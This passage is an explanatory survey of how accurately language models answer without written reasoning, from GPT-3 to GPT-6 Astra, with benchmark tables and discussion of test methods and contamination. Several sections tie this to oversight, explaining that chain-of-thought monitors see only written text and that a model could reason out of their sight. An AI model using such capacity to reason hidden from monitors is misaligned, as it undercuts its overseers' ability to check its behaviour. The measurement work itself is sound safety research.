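# How well AI models answer without written reasoning, from GPT-3 to GPT-6 Astra

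## What it means to answer without written reasoning

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Given a hard question, a current model usually writes out its reasoning before its answer. Researchers call this written reasoning a chain of thought, or CoT. They can also forbid it and require an immediate answer, and the share of questions the model then gets right is its no-CoT accuracy. Accuracy has risen both with and without CoT since OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020. Whether the gap between the two is shrinking depends on the task and on what a tester counts as an immediate answer, which is hard to define.

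### One pass through the model

Language models read and write text as tokens, which are short words, parts of longer words, numbers and punctuation marks. The model turns each token of the prompt into a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a series of layers, typically dozens of them. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models, each layer has two steps. An attention step lets each position in the text draw information from earlier positions, and a second step then transforms each position's vector separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the last position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary and picks one. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass, and it produces one new token. The model adds that token to the text and starts again from the first layer.

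Within a single pass, a model can do a lot of work in parallel, since each layer processes all positions together. But each layer can use only the results of the layers below it, so the number of layers limits how many dependent steps the model can take in sequence. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) points out that information in a transformer can get from later layers back to earlier ones only if the model writes it down as a token and reads it in again.

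Ryan Greenblatt's *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* (2026) includes, for example, the question "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" Nikola Tesla died at 86, and element 86 is radon. The question has two hops, where a hop is one fact lookup or inference whose result the next step needs.

If the model may write out its reasoning, it first produces "Tesla died at 86", one token per pass. The next passes start at the bottom layer with "86" already in the text, so they only have to look up the matching element. Each lookup can therefore use the full stack of layers.

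Now suppose the model must answer at once. The first token it produces has to be "Radon", or the beginning of that word. The model must retrieve the age, get it into a form that higher layers can use as an atomic number, and find the element, all before the top of the stack. If the age emerges only in the last few layers, there is almost nothing left to do the second lookup with, and no way to send the number back down for another try. (A question about the sum of Tesla's and Edison's ages at death would be kinder in this respect. The two lookups don't depend on each other, so the same layers could do both, and only the addition would have to wait.)

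*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) measures the limit as the longest chain of elementary operations that a model can run without passing through readable text. Adding *n* numbers counts as about log₂ *n* steps, because a machine can add them in pairs, then add the resulting sums in pairs, until one number is left. For a transformer with *L* layers, vectors of *D* numbers and a text of *T* tokens, the length of the chain, or depth, grows in proportion to *L* · (log *T* + log *D*). Doubling the number of layers therefore doubles the depth, while doubling the length of the text adds only about one step per layer. For the largest version of Gemma 3, a family of models from Google, the paper gives an upper bound of 11,662 steps. Each step is only a single operation, such as a multiplication or an addition, and retrieving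 one fact takes a great many of them.

Written reasoning leaves this figure where it is and gets around it. Every written token is a readable stopping point, so Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, assign a whole response with a chain of thought the same opaque depth as one forward pass. The total computation is another matter: a thousand tokens of reasoning can link up to a thousand passes, each building on the last. (Designs with recurrent depth, which send the model's internal state through some layers more than once per token, do raise the figure itself.)

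*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves that without a chain of thought, a transformer with a fixed number of layers and fixed numerical precision can solve only problems in a small class called AC⁰. Roughly, these are the problems that circuits of simple logic gates can solve in a fixed number of stages, however long the input is. With *T* written steps, the same transformer can solve any problem that a circuit of *T* gates can. In the paper's experiments, a chain of thought greatly improved accuracy on tasks such as repeated squaring, where each result feeds the next, and it helped most in models with few layers. A survey, *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), adds that a transformer with no limit on its written steps can simulate any computer program.

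These theorems apply to inputs that grow without limit, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues note of this whole line of work. They can't be used to work out how many hops a particular model with a particular number of layers will manage on a one-line question, so that has to be tested.

Researchers test how well models answer without written reasoning mainly because it matters for oversight. Developers increasingly use chain-of-thought monitors, automated systems that look for signs of misbehaviour before a model acts but can see only what it has written. Korbak and colleagues distinguish tasks on which a model needs to write its reasoning from tasks on which it merely tends to. When a model needs to, some of the reasoning has to appear in the text, though a reader may not understand it. A clean-looking chain of thought is only weak evidence of good behaviour on the other tasks, because the model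 could have reasoned without writing it down. Measuring no-CoT accuracy, meaning accuracy without a written chain of thought, is a way to find out which tasks are which. It shows what a model could do unseen, and Ward, Gould and Woodruff explicitly do not claim in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that current models are hiding anything. Still, the question has become more pressing. OpenAI monitors the chains of thought of GPT-6 Astra, its September 2026 model, throughout internal use, and its *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

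### Three conditions that look alike

Descriptions of a model as "non-reasoning" or "without thinking" can refer to quite different set-ups.

| Condition | What the model may write before its answer | A possible reply to the Tesla question |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning on | A long chain of thought, usually in a separate block | Several lines of working, then "Radon" |
| Thinking switched off | Steps inside the reply itself | "Tesla died at 86, and element 86 is radon." |
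| Forced immediate answer | Nothing | "Radon" |

Developers train reasoning models to write at length before they answer. Many providers let users switch this off, which removes the separate block of reasoning, but the model can still work through the problem in its visible reply. Before reasoning models existed, people got chains of thought by asking models to work this way. A model tested with thinking switched off therefore very often still writes a chain of thought, only a shorter one. Of these conditions, only the forced immediate answer counts as no-CoT.

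Studies of immediate answers may differ in whether they allow output before the answer. Greenblatt's *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* (2025) reports that repeating a question several times in the prompt improves immediate answers, and another paper found a similar effect at about the same time. Greenblatt commented that the other paper seemed to have disabled extended thinking without forbidding output before the answer. If so, the two results are about different things. Greenblatt strips out a few stock openings, such as "the answer is", and counts a reply as wrong if any other words come before the answer, even if the answer itself is correct.

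Runs with reasoning turned on are still useful as a control when studying how models answer without it. Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from late 2025, got 96.8% of Greenblatt's multi-hop questions right when it could reason, and 99.7% of the single lookups that make them up. So when it gets one of these questions wrong without reasoning, it usually knows the facts but can't chain them together before answering.

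### How testers force an immediate answer

The simplest way to get a model to answer without written reasoning is to instruct it to. For mathematics problems, Greenblatt told models to answer immediately in a fixed format, with "No explanation, no words, no reasoning, just the number." Models sometimes write out reasoning despite such instructions, so he also put ten example problems before the real question, each followed only by its answer. A model that has just seen these examples is likely to answer in the same way.

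Prefilling is stronger. Some providers let the tester write the opening words of the model's reply, which the model then has to continue. If the reply already begins with "Answer:", the natural next token is the answer. This worked with Anthropic's models. For models that couldn't be prefilled, Greenblatt added "Answer:" to the end of the user's message, which has a similar but weaker effect.

Ward and colleagues tested 14 models on 43 benchmarks. They wrote separate prompts for each benchmark and also used structured-output constraints, which make the software accept only replies of a set form. This works well when the answer is a letter or a number, but less well when it is long. A model writing a program can put its reasoning in the comments, and even a strict prompt may not prevent all of this. A model also needs several passes to write a name of several tokens, but this is harmless because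 the first token already has to be right.

The last part is to check that the model complied. Some reasoning happens in tokens that the user never sees, so an answer that looks immediate may have come after a lot of reasoning. Providers usually report how many reasoning tokens a reply used, and testers check that the number is zero. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026) describes a run in which the testers left Astra's reasoning effort at "low" and told it to work in "immediate-recall mode", with the final answer as its very first token. Astra complied almost perfectly and used no hidden reasoning tokens. The comparison model, GPT-5.5, had been run earlier with its effort set to "none" and a different system prompt. The testers doubt that this matters, but the wording could account for a small part of the difference between the two models.

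All these methods probably underestimate what models can do without written reasoning, so a no-CoT score is best read as a lower bound. Ward and colleagues note that a forced short answer is unusual for a model that was rewarded in training for reasoning at length, and that better prompting might raise scores.

### Models that will not stop reasoning

Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released in late 2025, has no setting that turns its reasoning off, so Greenblatt used what he called a somewhat hacky workaround in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*. He reached the model through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, and prefilled the reply. He used twenty worked examples because these made the model reason far less often. He marked a reply wrong if any reasoning came back with it.

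The resulting score could be too low or too high. It could be too low because the set-up is unlike anything the model is normally given, which may hurt its answers, and because some replies count as wrong only because the model reasoned. It could be too high because the model might sometimes reason without OpenRouter returning the text. Greenblatt put the chance of a serious overestimate from this cause at a bit under 10%, and he had decent grounds. He capped replies at 20 tokens, and lifting the cap changed little. Gemini 3 Pro also stayed near chance on four-hop questions, where hidden reasoning should have helped it most.

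The opposite error seems to affect the arithmetic results in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*. With filler tokens (meaningless text between question and answer, here a count from 1 to 100), the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 43.2% to 56.8%, while that of Gemini 3 Pro fell from 53.2% to 31.8%. The fall is more likely due to replies voided for containing reasoning than to weaker arithmetic in the newer model, since Greenblatt reports in the multi-hop work that some filler settings make the Gemini models return reasoning much more often. An immediate-answer score for a Gemini model therefore partly reflects how well the tester prevented it from writing out its reasoning.

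### Contamination and saturation

Two faults in the tests themselves can spoil a comparison even when every answer really is immediate.

Contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, is a particular problem when testing models without written reasoning. A model that has memorised the answer to a long problem can recall it in one step, so the problem no longer tests reasoning and the result overstates the model's ability. Greenblatt found what looks like a clear case. Opus 4.5 immediately answered 80–90% of questions correctly on MATH, a standard collection of competition problems, and on past papers of the American school contests AMC and AIME. It did as well on the hard questions as on the easy ones, although accuracy should fall with difficulty if a model is really solving the problems. Greenblatt then put together 907 problems, mostly from a middle-school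 contest and from little-known Hungarian competitions. Opus 4.5 scored 45% on these, and its accuracy did fall with difficulty. He still suspects that most of these problems are in the training data, though probably without the answer beside them. To limit further contamination, both he and Ward and colleagues keep their question sets off the open web and share them on request.

A benchmark is saturated when scores are so close to the maximum that it no longer separates models or levels of difficulty. In the September 2026 tests, Astra scored 98% or more on ten of 37 benchmarks, compared with four for GPT-5.5. Saturation is a problem for any measure that depends on finding where a model starts to fail, such as the time horizon, which is how long humans take to solve tasks that a model is expected to solve half the time.

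Saturation also distorts the comparison with written reasoning. When a model already gets 97% of a test right with written reasoning, that score can barely rise, so any improvement in its immediate answers will narrow the gap in percentage points. The gap might still be widening on harder questions.

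## Direct answers in the GPT-3 era, 2020 to 2024

GPT-3, which OpenAI published in May 2020, continued the pattern of its prompt. If the prompt paired questions with answers and no reasoning, GPT-3 answered the next question the same way, so testers didn't have to forbid written reasoning. Papers from these years call this standard prompting or direct answering. The resulting scores are no-CoT scores, though the papers don't use that term.

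### Arithmetic by number of digits, 2020

Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, compared eight versions of GPT-3, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training). They wrote ten arithmetic tests of 2,000 random problems each, in the form "What is 48 plus 76?", and counted only exact answers. Sometimes the prompt began with 50 solved examples, sometimes with one or none. The largest version scored as follows:

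| Digits | Addition, 50 examples | Subtraction, 50 examples | Addition, no examples | Subtraction, no examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 98.9% | 76.9% | 58.0% |
| 3 | 80.4% | 94.2% | 34.2% | 48.3% |
| 4 | 25.5% | 26.8% | 4.0% | 7.5% |
| 5 | 9.3% | 9.9% | 0.7% | 0.8% |

Long sums are hard to answer directly partly because of carrying. Carries move from the last digit towards the first, but the model writes the first digits first, so it has to work out the carries before it can reliably write its first token.

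GPT-3 also did badly on problems such as 6+(4*8), which have three one-digit numbers and two operations, the second of which needs the result of the first. The largest version got only 21.3% of them right, even with examples. Brown and colleagues didn't test one-digit operations separately, so it isn't clear how much of the difficulty came from chaining them. But a model with perfect scores on two-digit addition presumably had little trouble with numbers this small.

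Accuracy rose steeply with model size. On two-digit addition with examples, the smallest version scored 2.0%, the 6.7-billion-parameter version 11.9%, the 13-billion version 55.5% and the full model 100%. On three-digit addition, the three larger versions scored 0.9%, 8.4% and 80.4%. The choice of sizes explains some of the apparent jump at the top, which people often cite as sudden. The full model had about thirteen times as many parameters as the next largest, while the earlier steps were roughly two- to threefold, and it had 96 layers instead of 40. Counting only fully correct answers also makes the jump sharper. A model that gets each digit of a three-digit answer right half the time, independently, will score 12.5%, and one that gets each digit right 90% of the time will score 73%.

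GPT-3 was probably calculating sums rather than recalling memorised answers, but doing it better with numbers that appeared often in its training text. Brown and colleagues searched its training data for the three-digit problems, written with symbols or with the word "plus" or "minus", and found 17 of the 2,000 additions and 2 of the 2,000 subtractions. Wrong answers often had a missing carry, which suggests an error in calculation rather than memory. A survey, *Language Model Behavior* (2023), reports later work in which accuracy on arithmetic closely followed how often the numbers appear in text.

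### Word problems with and without written steps, 2022

In 2021 OpenAI released GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 grade-school word problems that need only the four basic operations. In a typical problem, a man writes a 3-page letter to each of 2 friends twice a week, and the model must work out how many pages he writes in a year. The arithmetic is easy (3 × 2 × 2 × 52 = 624), but the model has to extract the numbers from the story and combine them in several steps.

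Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave models these problems with two different prompts. Both prompts began with the same eight example questions, but one included only the answer to each, while the other included a few sentences of working before each answer. They did not retrain the models, so the comparison is between the same model with and without written steps.

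| Model | Parameters | GSM8K, direct answer | GSM8K, written steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 family | 350 million | 2.2% | 0.5% |
| GPT-3 family | 1.3 billion | 2.4% | 0.5% |
| GPT-3 family | 6.7 billion | 4.0% | 2.4% |
| GPT-3 family | 175 billion | 15.6% | 46.9% |
| Codex (OpenAI's programming model) | not given | 19.7% | 63.1% |
| PaLM (Google) | 8 billion | 4.9% | 4.1% |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 9.6% | 29.9% |
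| PaLM | 540 billion | 17.9% | 56.9% |

The GPT-3 models in this table differ from the 2020 models. They are presumably later versions that OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions (the largest is text-davinci-002), and their sizes are also presumed. The two papers' scores therefore can't be joined into one line for "GPT-3".

In 2022, the gap between direct answers and written reasoning grew with model size. From the smallest PaLM model to the largest, accuracy rose by 13 points with direct answers and by almost 53 points with written steps. Small models did slightly worse when they wrote out their steps, because the steps were fluent but illogical.

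Direct answers improved a lot with model size when a problem needed only a step or two. Wei and colleagues described direct answering as having a "flat scaling curve" on many reasoning tasks, which is fair for GSM8K but not for some easier problems they tested. On SVAMP, a set of simpler word problems, PaLM's direct score rose from 15.1% to 48.2% to 69.4% across its three sizes, and written steps added less than 10 points for the largest model. On MAWPS, another collection of word problems, the largest PaLM got 94.1% of single-operation problems right with or without written steps. On multi-step problems, it got 42.2% right directly and 94.7% with steps.

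The order of reasoning and answer also mattered. LaMDA, another Google model, scored 14.3% on GSM8K when it gave its reasoning first, but 6.1% when it gave its answer first, about the same as its 6.5% with no reasoning. If the examples had only been reminding the model of relevant knowledge, the order should have mattered less. Writing a row of dots before the answer, an early test of filler tokens, didn't help either.

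The number of steps can't explain every failure, however. One task was to join the last letters of two names, so that "Lady Gaga" gives "ya". The largest PaLM model got 7.6% right when it answered directly and nearly 100% with written steps. The two letters don't depend on each other, so a model could look both up at once. In an informal test of ten names, a GPT-3 model joined the *first* letters correctly nine times without written steps. Models probably had far less practice with last letters, and an unfamiliar lookup may use more of the network than a familiar one.

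### BIG-Bench Hard and the evidence gathered in 2024

In 2022, Suzgun and colleagues introduced BIG-Bench Hard, a collection made up largely of algorithmic, arithmetic and logical problems. It became a standard place to compare direct answers with chains of thought. Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, ran 14 models on it, as part of a larger study with 20 datasets. The average was 50.3% for direct answers and 65.6% with written steps. Some of their results, with GSM8K alongside:

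| Model | GSM8K, direct | GSM8K, written steps | BIG-Bench Hard, direct | BIG-Bench Hard, written steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 6.9% | 29.6% | 31.9% | 29.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.5% | 85.4% | 45.6% | 62.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 37.0% | 85.6% | 54.8% | 78.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 31.8% | 94.1% | 49.7% | 77.7% |
| GPT-4o | 58.8% | 95.8% | 64.5% | 84.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62.2% | 96.1% | 56.9% | 83.6% |

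The BIG-Bench Hard questions in this study were multiple choice, so the direct scores include lucky guesses. GSM8K answers are numbers, which are much harder to guess.

By 2024 the best direct scores on GSM8K were about three times those of 2022. Sprague and colleagues told models to answer at once and checked that the answer came early in the reply on average, which is a looser test than rejecting every reply with words before the answer. They also didn't prefill the replies of closed models such as GPT-4o. Some replies may therefore have included short working, but hardly enough to explain a rise of 40 points.

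The effect of size had changed too. Llama 3.1 8B had about one sixty-seventh as many parameters as the largest PaLM, but it matched PaLM's direct score and beat its score with written steps by 28 points. Increasing Llama's size from 8 to 70 billion parameters doubled its direct score on GSM8K and left its score with steps unchanged, the reverse of the 2022 pattern. But GSM8K had become easy for models that could write out their steps. On MATH, the harder collection of competition problems, the same increase in size added 9 points to the direct score and 17 to the score with steps, so the gap widened there even though it narrowed on GSM8K.

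Sprague and colleagues also searched 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences and combined the results of the 110 that compared chains of thought with direct answers, which gave 1,218 comparisons. Written steps raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, the average score was 56.8% with steps and 56.1% without. Their own experiments gave similar results, with written steps raising scores from 22.6% to 50.2% on mathematics and from 74.8% to 75.7% on commonsense questions.

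The benefit of written steps was narrow on MMLU, a broad exam covering many school and university subjects. Questions with an equals sign in their text or in the model's reply accounted for as much as 95% of the total gain. StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions designed to need several steps, was among the exceptions, with consistent improvement in ten of the models. But these questions need little calculation between the steps, and the gains were mostly small.

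This doesn't mean that models reasoned well without writing on all the other tasks, because many commonsense questions need little reasoning of any kind. A model that has the relevant fact may need only one pass to answer, and writing more won't supply a fact it lacks.

### Where immediate answers seemed to fail

Sprague and colleagues then tried to find out which part of solving a problem causes direct answers to fail. They separated planning, or turning the question into a formal set of steps, from execution, or carrying out those steps. For GSM8K, a model first wrote a short Python program as its plan. It then answered immediately, worked through the program in writing, or passed it to a Python interpreter. On many datasets, having a plan before answering immediately accounted for only a minority of the gain over direct answers, which suggests that planning was not the main obstacle. Working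 through the steps in writing helped much more, and the interpreter usually did best.

Models therefore struggled mostly with keeping track of intermediate results. This is consistent with the fixed number of layers in a forward pass, and with the 2020 and 2022 results, in which accuracy fell as sums got longer or problems needed more steps. By 2024 the common view was that models could answer questions of knowledge, language and common sense directly, which also uses less computation, but should write out their work, or preferably use a calculator or solver, when a problem involves calculation.

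This was sound practical advice, but it is weaker as a claim about what immediate answers could ever do. Wei and colleagues had called standard prompting "only a lower bound" on models' capabilities, meaning that models could do more if allowed to write. The evidence for a low limit on what immediate answers could achieve came from a few model families, and the 2024 scores on GSM8K were already well above what the PaLM results would have suggested. Sprague and colleagues also mentioned work by Deng and colleagues on training models to internalise steps they had previously written out. Such training might raise direct scores without adding layers.

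### Why the old scores don't give a clean trend

Contamination is the main problem with using GSM8K to track direct-answer accuracy from 2022 until now. The questions have been public since 2021, so a rise in accuracy would reflect both better reasoning and more exposure to the questions in training.

To measure the exposure, *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) used 1,205 new problems that people wrote in the style of GSM8K, without help from any language model. The new problems closely matched the old ones: annotators shown four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, against 20% by chance, and people solved the new problems at least as fast as the old. Yet some models scored up to 8% worse on the new problems. Almost every version of the Phi and Mistral models scored lower,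 and models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K tended to drop further. *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) found a similar pattern with altered GSM8K questions. Gemma 2 2B made logical errors on 6% more of the altered questions than of the originals, compared with only about 1% more for GPT-4o.

The leading models tested by Zhang and colleagues scored almost as well on new problems as on GSM8K, but they wrote out their steps, so the result does not rule out contamination in the best direct scores of 2024. A strong model that has seen a question before can still solve a new one by working through it. Zhang and colleagues think this, rather than the absence of GSM8K from the training data, is the likelier reason the leading models did so well. Without written steps, the same model might recall the answer to the old problem but fail on the new one, so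 the drop could be much larger. Sprague and colleagues did not address contamination in their models, except by including a version of GSM8K with larger numbers. GPT-4o's direct score fell from 58.8% to 26.0% on that version, but larger numbers also make the arithmetic harder, so the fall can't be attributed to memorization.

Even without contamination, the old results would be hard to compare with newer ones, because Wei and colleagues gave eight examples, while the 2024 scores above come from prompts with none. With written steps, the best models had also already reached 96% on GSM8K, which left little room for improvement. The arithmetic tests of 2020 are easier to reuse because anyone can generate new random sums, though scores on two-digit addition had reached 100% from the start. New word problems have to be written by hand and then kept private to avoid contamination. Zhang and colleagues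 held theirs back but committed to publishing them by June 2025.

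## Competition mathematics and arithmetic from GPT-3.5 to Gemini 3 Pro

In December 2025 Ryan Greenblatt tested old and new models on the same fresh problems, which avoids most of the trouble with GSM8K. For *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* he collected 907 fairly easy problems from school mathematics contests and used a program to generate 3,000 arithmetic expressions. Each prompt began with ten solved examples from the same set (apparently twenty for the Gemini models). He ran 21 models, from GPT-3.5 to Gemini 3 Pro, on the contest problems and 17 of them on the arithmetic.

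### Finding problems that models had not memorised

Greenblatt first tried the usual sources, which were the AMC, the AIME (a harder exam for students who do well in the AMC) and MATH, a set of 12,500 high-school competition questions. Many of the MATH questions come from the AMC and AIME, according to *RIMO* (2025), which introduces a benchmark of olympiad problems. Greenblatt discarded all three sources because Opus 4.5 scored 80–90% without written reasoning, regardless of difficulty, which suggested memorisation. *RIMO* reports that the best systems of 2025 scored only a little higher on MATH, at over 90%, but such scores normally come from models that write out their working.

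Benchmarks can avoid memorised answers by using only new problems. *MathArena* (2025), a public benchmark, takes its problems from competitions that have just taken place and flags any model released after the competition. This protects well against memorisation but is less suited to testing immediate answers, because new contests supply few problems that are easy enough. A contest that is new to one model may also be in the next model's training data, so comparing a long series of models would require constantly replacing the problems.

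Greenblatt took about 600 problems from the state and national rounds of MATHCOUNTS, an American middle-school contest, and about 250 from little-known Hungarian high-school competitions. Only about 40 were new, from the latest HMMT, a high-school tournament run by Harvard and MIT students. He wanted the most varied and tricky problems that a typical AIME participant could solve in one to ten minutes. Developers have little reason to train a model specifically on problems this easy or this obscure.

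To check the new set, he had Opus 4.5 rate the difficulty of each problem from 1 to 10 and estimate how many minutes a typical AIME qualifier would need. On this scale, a 3 is a challenging middle-school problem, a 5 is a mid-range AMC problem for older students, and an 8 is a typical AIME problem. He then compared both estimates with how accurately Opus 4.5 and Opus 4 answered immediately. Both models did steadily worse as the difficulty rating or estimated time rose, and this held separately for the MATHCOUNTS, Hungarian and HMMT problems. At a given difficulty, accuracy was similar across the three groups.

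Having Opus 4.5 rate the problems on which it is then tested is a little circular, since its difficulty ratings may partly reflect which problems it tends to get wrong. But the same kind of rating had no relation to accuracy on MATH, AIME and AMC, so the check can evidently detect heavy memorisation, though it is less good at detecting a moderate amount. Only the HMMT problems were certainly too new for Opus 4.5 to have seen, and there are just 40 of them, so a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 15 points either way. The older problems could therefore be somewhat contaminated without their scores standing out.

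### The generated arithmetic

The arithmetic set has no such problem, because nobody can have memorised the answers to random expressions this long. Each has six to eight whole numbers between −99 and 99, joined by five to seven operations. One of Greenblatt's examples, in the notation of the programming language Python, is:

(77 − −56) − (−65 − (((−35 * 23) // 30) * −68))

The double slash means division rounded down to a whole number. The innermost product is −805. Dividing by 30 gives −26.83, which rounds down to −27, and multiplying by −68 gives 1,836. Subtracting this from −65 gives −1,901. The first bracket is 133, so the answer is 133 + 1,901 = 2,034. A model can work out the first bracket at any time, but it must do the other five operations in order, and it must finish everything before it writes the "2". Rounding −26.83 to −26, as many people would, gives 1,966 instead.

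These are much harder than the three-number problems that GPT-3 mostly failed in 2020.

As with GPT-3's sums, counting only fully correct answers exaggerates differences in skill. If every expression had six equally hard operations and a model's errors were independent, GPT-4.1's score of 15.8% would mean it got 74% of single operations right, and Opus 4.5's score of 46.8% would mean it got 88% right.

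### Scores by developer

The table gives the share of problems each model answered correctly when the prompt stated the problem once, with nothing between the problem and the answer. Dates are for each model's first release.

| Developer | Model | Released | Contest problems | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-3.5 | November 2022 | 10.9% | 6.7% |
| OpenAI | GPT-4 | March 2023 | 16.6% | 10.5% |
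| OpenAI | GPT-4o | May 2024 | 19.2% | 15.0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 20.2% | 15.8% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 20.9% | 15.7% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 27.0% | 25.0% |
| Anthropic | Haiku 3 | March 2024 | 9.7% | 5.3% |
| Anthropic | Opus 3 | March 2024 | 19.2% | not tested |
| Anthropic | Sonnet 3.5 | June 2024 | 20.9% | not tested |
| Anthropic | Haiku 3.5 | October 2024 | 12.1% | 7.8% |
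| Anthropic | Sonnet 3.6 | October 2024 | 21.2% | not tested |
| Anthropic | Sonnet 3.7 | February 2025 | 23.3% | not tested |
| Anthropic | Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | 30.2% | 28.3% |
| Anthropic | Opus 4 | May 2025 | 37.0% | 44.0% |
| Anthropic | Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 35.1% | 36.8% |
| Anthropic | Haiku 4.5 | October 2025 | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| Anthropic | Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 45.2% | 46.8% |
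| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 39.4% | 43.2% |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 47.1% | 53.2% |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V3 | December 2024 | 28.2% | 16.7% |
| Alibaba | Qwen3 235B | April 2025 | 31.6% | 16.2% |

The arithmetic scores in the table seem to come from a subset of 600 expressions. Greenblatt got almost the same results on all 3,000 for the models he ran, with 46.2% for Opus 4.5 and 15.3% for GPT-4.1. The contest scores have a margin of error of about three points, so Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro are effectively tied. Another baseline run of Gemini 3 Pro scored 46.1%, and both its scores depend on the workaround Greenblatt needed to stop it from reasoning.

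The accuracy of OpenAI's models on the contest problems rose by only 4.3 points in the 32 months between GPT-4 and GPT-5.1, and most of that gain came with GPT-4o. The three models from GPT-4o to GPT-5.1 are within two points of each other on the contest problems and within one on arithmetic. GPT-5.2, released just a month after GPT-5.1, gained 6 points on the contest problems and 9 on arithmetic.

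Opus 3, Anthropic's largest model at the time, got 19.2% of the contest problems right, the same as GPT-4o, which came out two months later. Opus 4 nearly doubled that score, and Opus 4.5 reached 45.2% within 20 months of Opus 3's release. Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 all came out in November 2025, and the first two each got more than twice as many problems right as GPT-5.1. Someone who tested only OpenAI's models up to then would have concluded that immediate answers had stopped improving.

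Release date doesn't predict scores well within Anthropic's range either. Anthropic sells its models in three tiers, with Haiku the smallest and cheapest, Sonnet in the middle and Opus at the top. Sonnet 4.5 came out four months after Opus 4 and scored slightly lower. Haiku 4.5 came out later still and scored only a little higher than Sonnet 3.7. The tiers explain only part of the differences, because scores also rose within each tier, from 9.7% to 24.5% for Haiku, from 20.9% to 35.1% for Sonnet and from 19.2% to 45.2% for Opus. Anthropic doesn't publish the sizes of its models, so some of the rise within a tier could be due to size.

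Greenblatt could prefill the replies of Anthropic's models but not OpenAI's, so their prompts weren't identical. This is unlikely to explain much of the gap. Even with a prefilled reply, Opus 3 only matched GPT-4o. The open-weight Chinese models DeepSeek V3 and Qwen3 had the same prompt as OpenAI's models and beat GPT-5.1 by 7 and 11 points.

Across all developers, most of the rise in the best contest score came within about a year. The best score among these models was 16.6% in March 2023 and 21.2% in October 2024. DeepSeek V3 then reached 28.2%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 39.4% and Gemini 3 Pro 47.1%, so the record more than doubled in 13 months. The exact timing depends on which models Greenblatt included, and he didn't test GPT-4.5 or any Gemini model before 2.5. The rise continued after Gemini 3 Pro. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* gives 39% for GPT-5.5 and 77% for Astra on 897 competition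 problems from what appears to be the same set.

Greenblatt notes that the mix of easy and hard problems is somewhat arbitrary, so ten points at the bottom of the scale may represent a very different amount of progress from ten points near the top. With more AIME problems, all the scores would be lower and the ratios between them would change, so the scores don't show that Opus 4.5 is "twice as good" as GPT-5.1 at mathematics without written reasoning.

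### Two geometry problems

Greenblatt lists ten randomly chosen problems that should take an AIME qualifier three to four minutes, by Opus 4.5's estimates. Opus 4.5 answered six correctly when the prompt repeated the problem five times. Repeating the problem this way raises its overall score from 45% to 51%.

One problem that it answered correctly was to find the area of an isosceles trapezoid with legs of 30 cm, diagonals of 40 cm and a longer base of 50 cm. A leg, a diagonal and the longer base form a right-angled triangle, because 30² + 40² = 50². The area of this triangle is half of 30 × 40, or 600 square centimetres. It is also half of 50 times the height of the trapezoid, so the height is 24 cm. Each leg covers √(30² − 24²) = 18 cm of the longer base, which leaves 50 − 36 = 14 cm for the shorter base. The average of the two bases is 32 cm, so the area of the trapezoid is 32 × 24 = 768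 square centimetres.

A model might shorten this long calculation by recognising the triangle, because 3-4-5 triangles are very common in contest problems, and so is the 18-24-30 triangle at each end of the trapezoid. After recognising both triangles, it would only have to find the shorter base and then the area. Greenblatt's results don't show which method Opus 4.5 used.

It got another problem wrong that looks no harder. In a triangle *ABC*, sin *A* = 3/5 and cos *B* = 5/13. The task is to find cos *C* as a fraction *p*/*q* in lowest terms and to answer with *p* times *q*. The first two steps are again standard triangles: cos *A* = 4/5 and sin *B* = 12/13, and a model could retrieve both at the same time. Because the angles of a triangle add up to 180°,

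cos *C* = sin *A* sin *B* − cos *A* cos *B* = 36/65 − 20/65 = 16/65.

The answer is therefore 16 × 65 = 1,040. (Cos *A* can't be −4/5, because *A* and *B* would then add up to more than 180°.)

Asking for *pq* turns the fraction into a whole number that is easy to mark. A student who has written down 16/65 can do the multiplication in a few seconds. A model that has to answer at once must do it internally, after the subtraction and any simplification of the fraction. It could reach 16/65 and have no layers left for the last step, and it would then score the same as a model that had made no progress. This may have happened to Opus 4.5, but we can't tell from one wrong answer where the error was.

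### Label errors and remaining contamination

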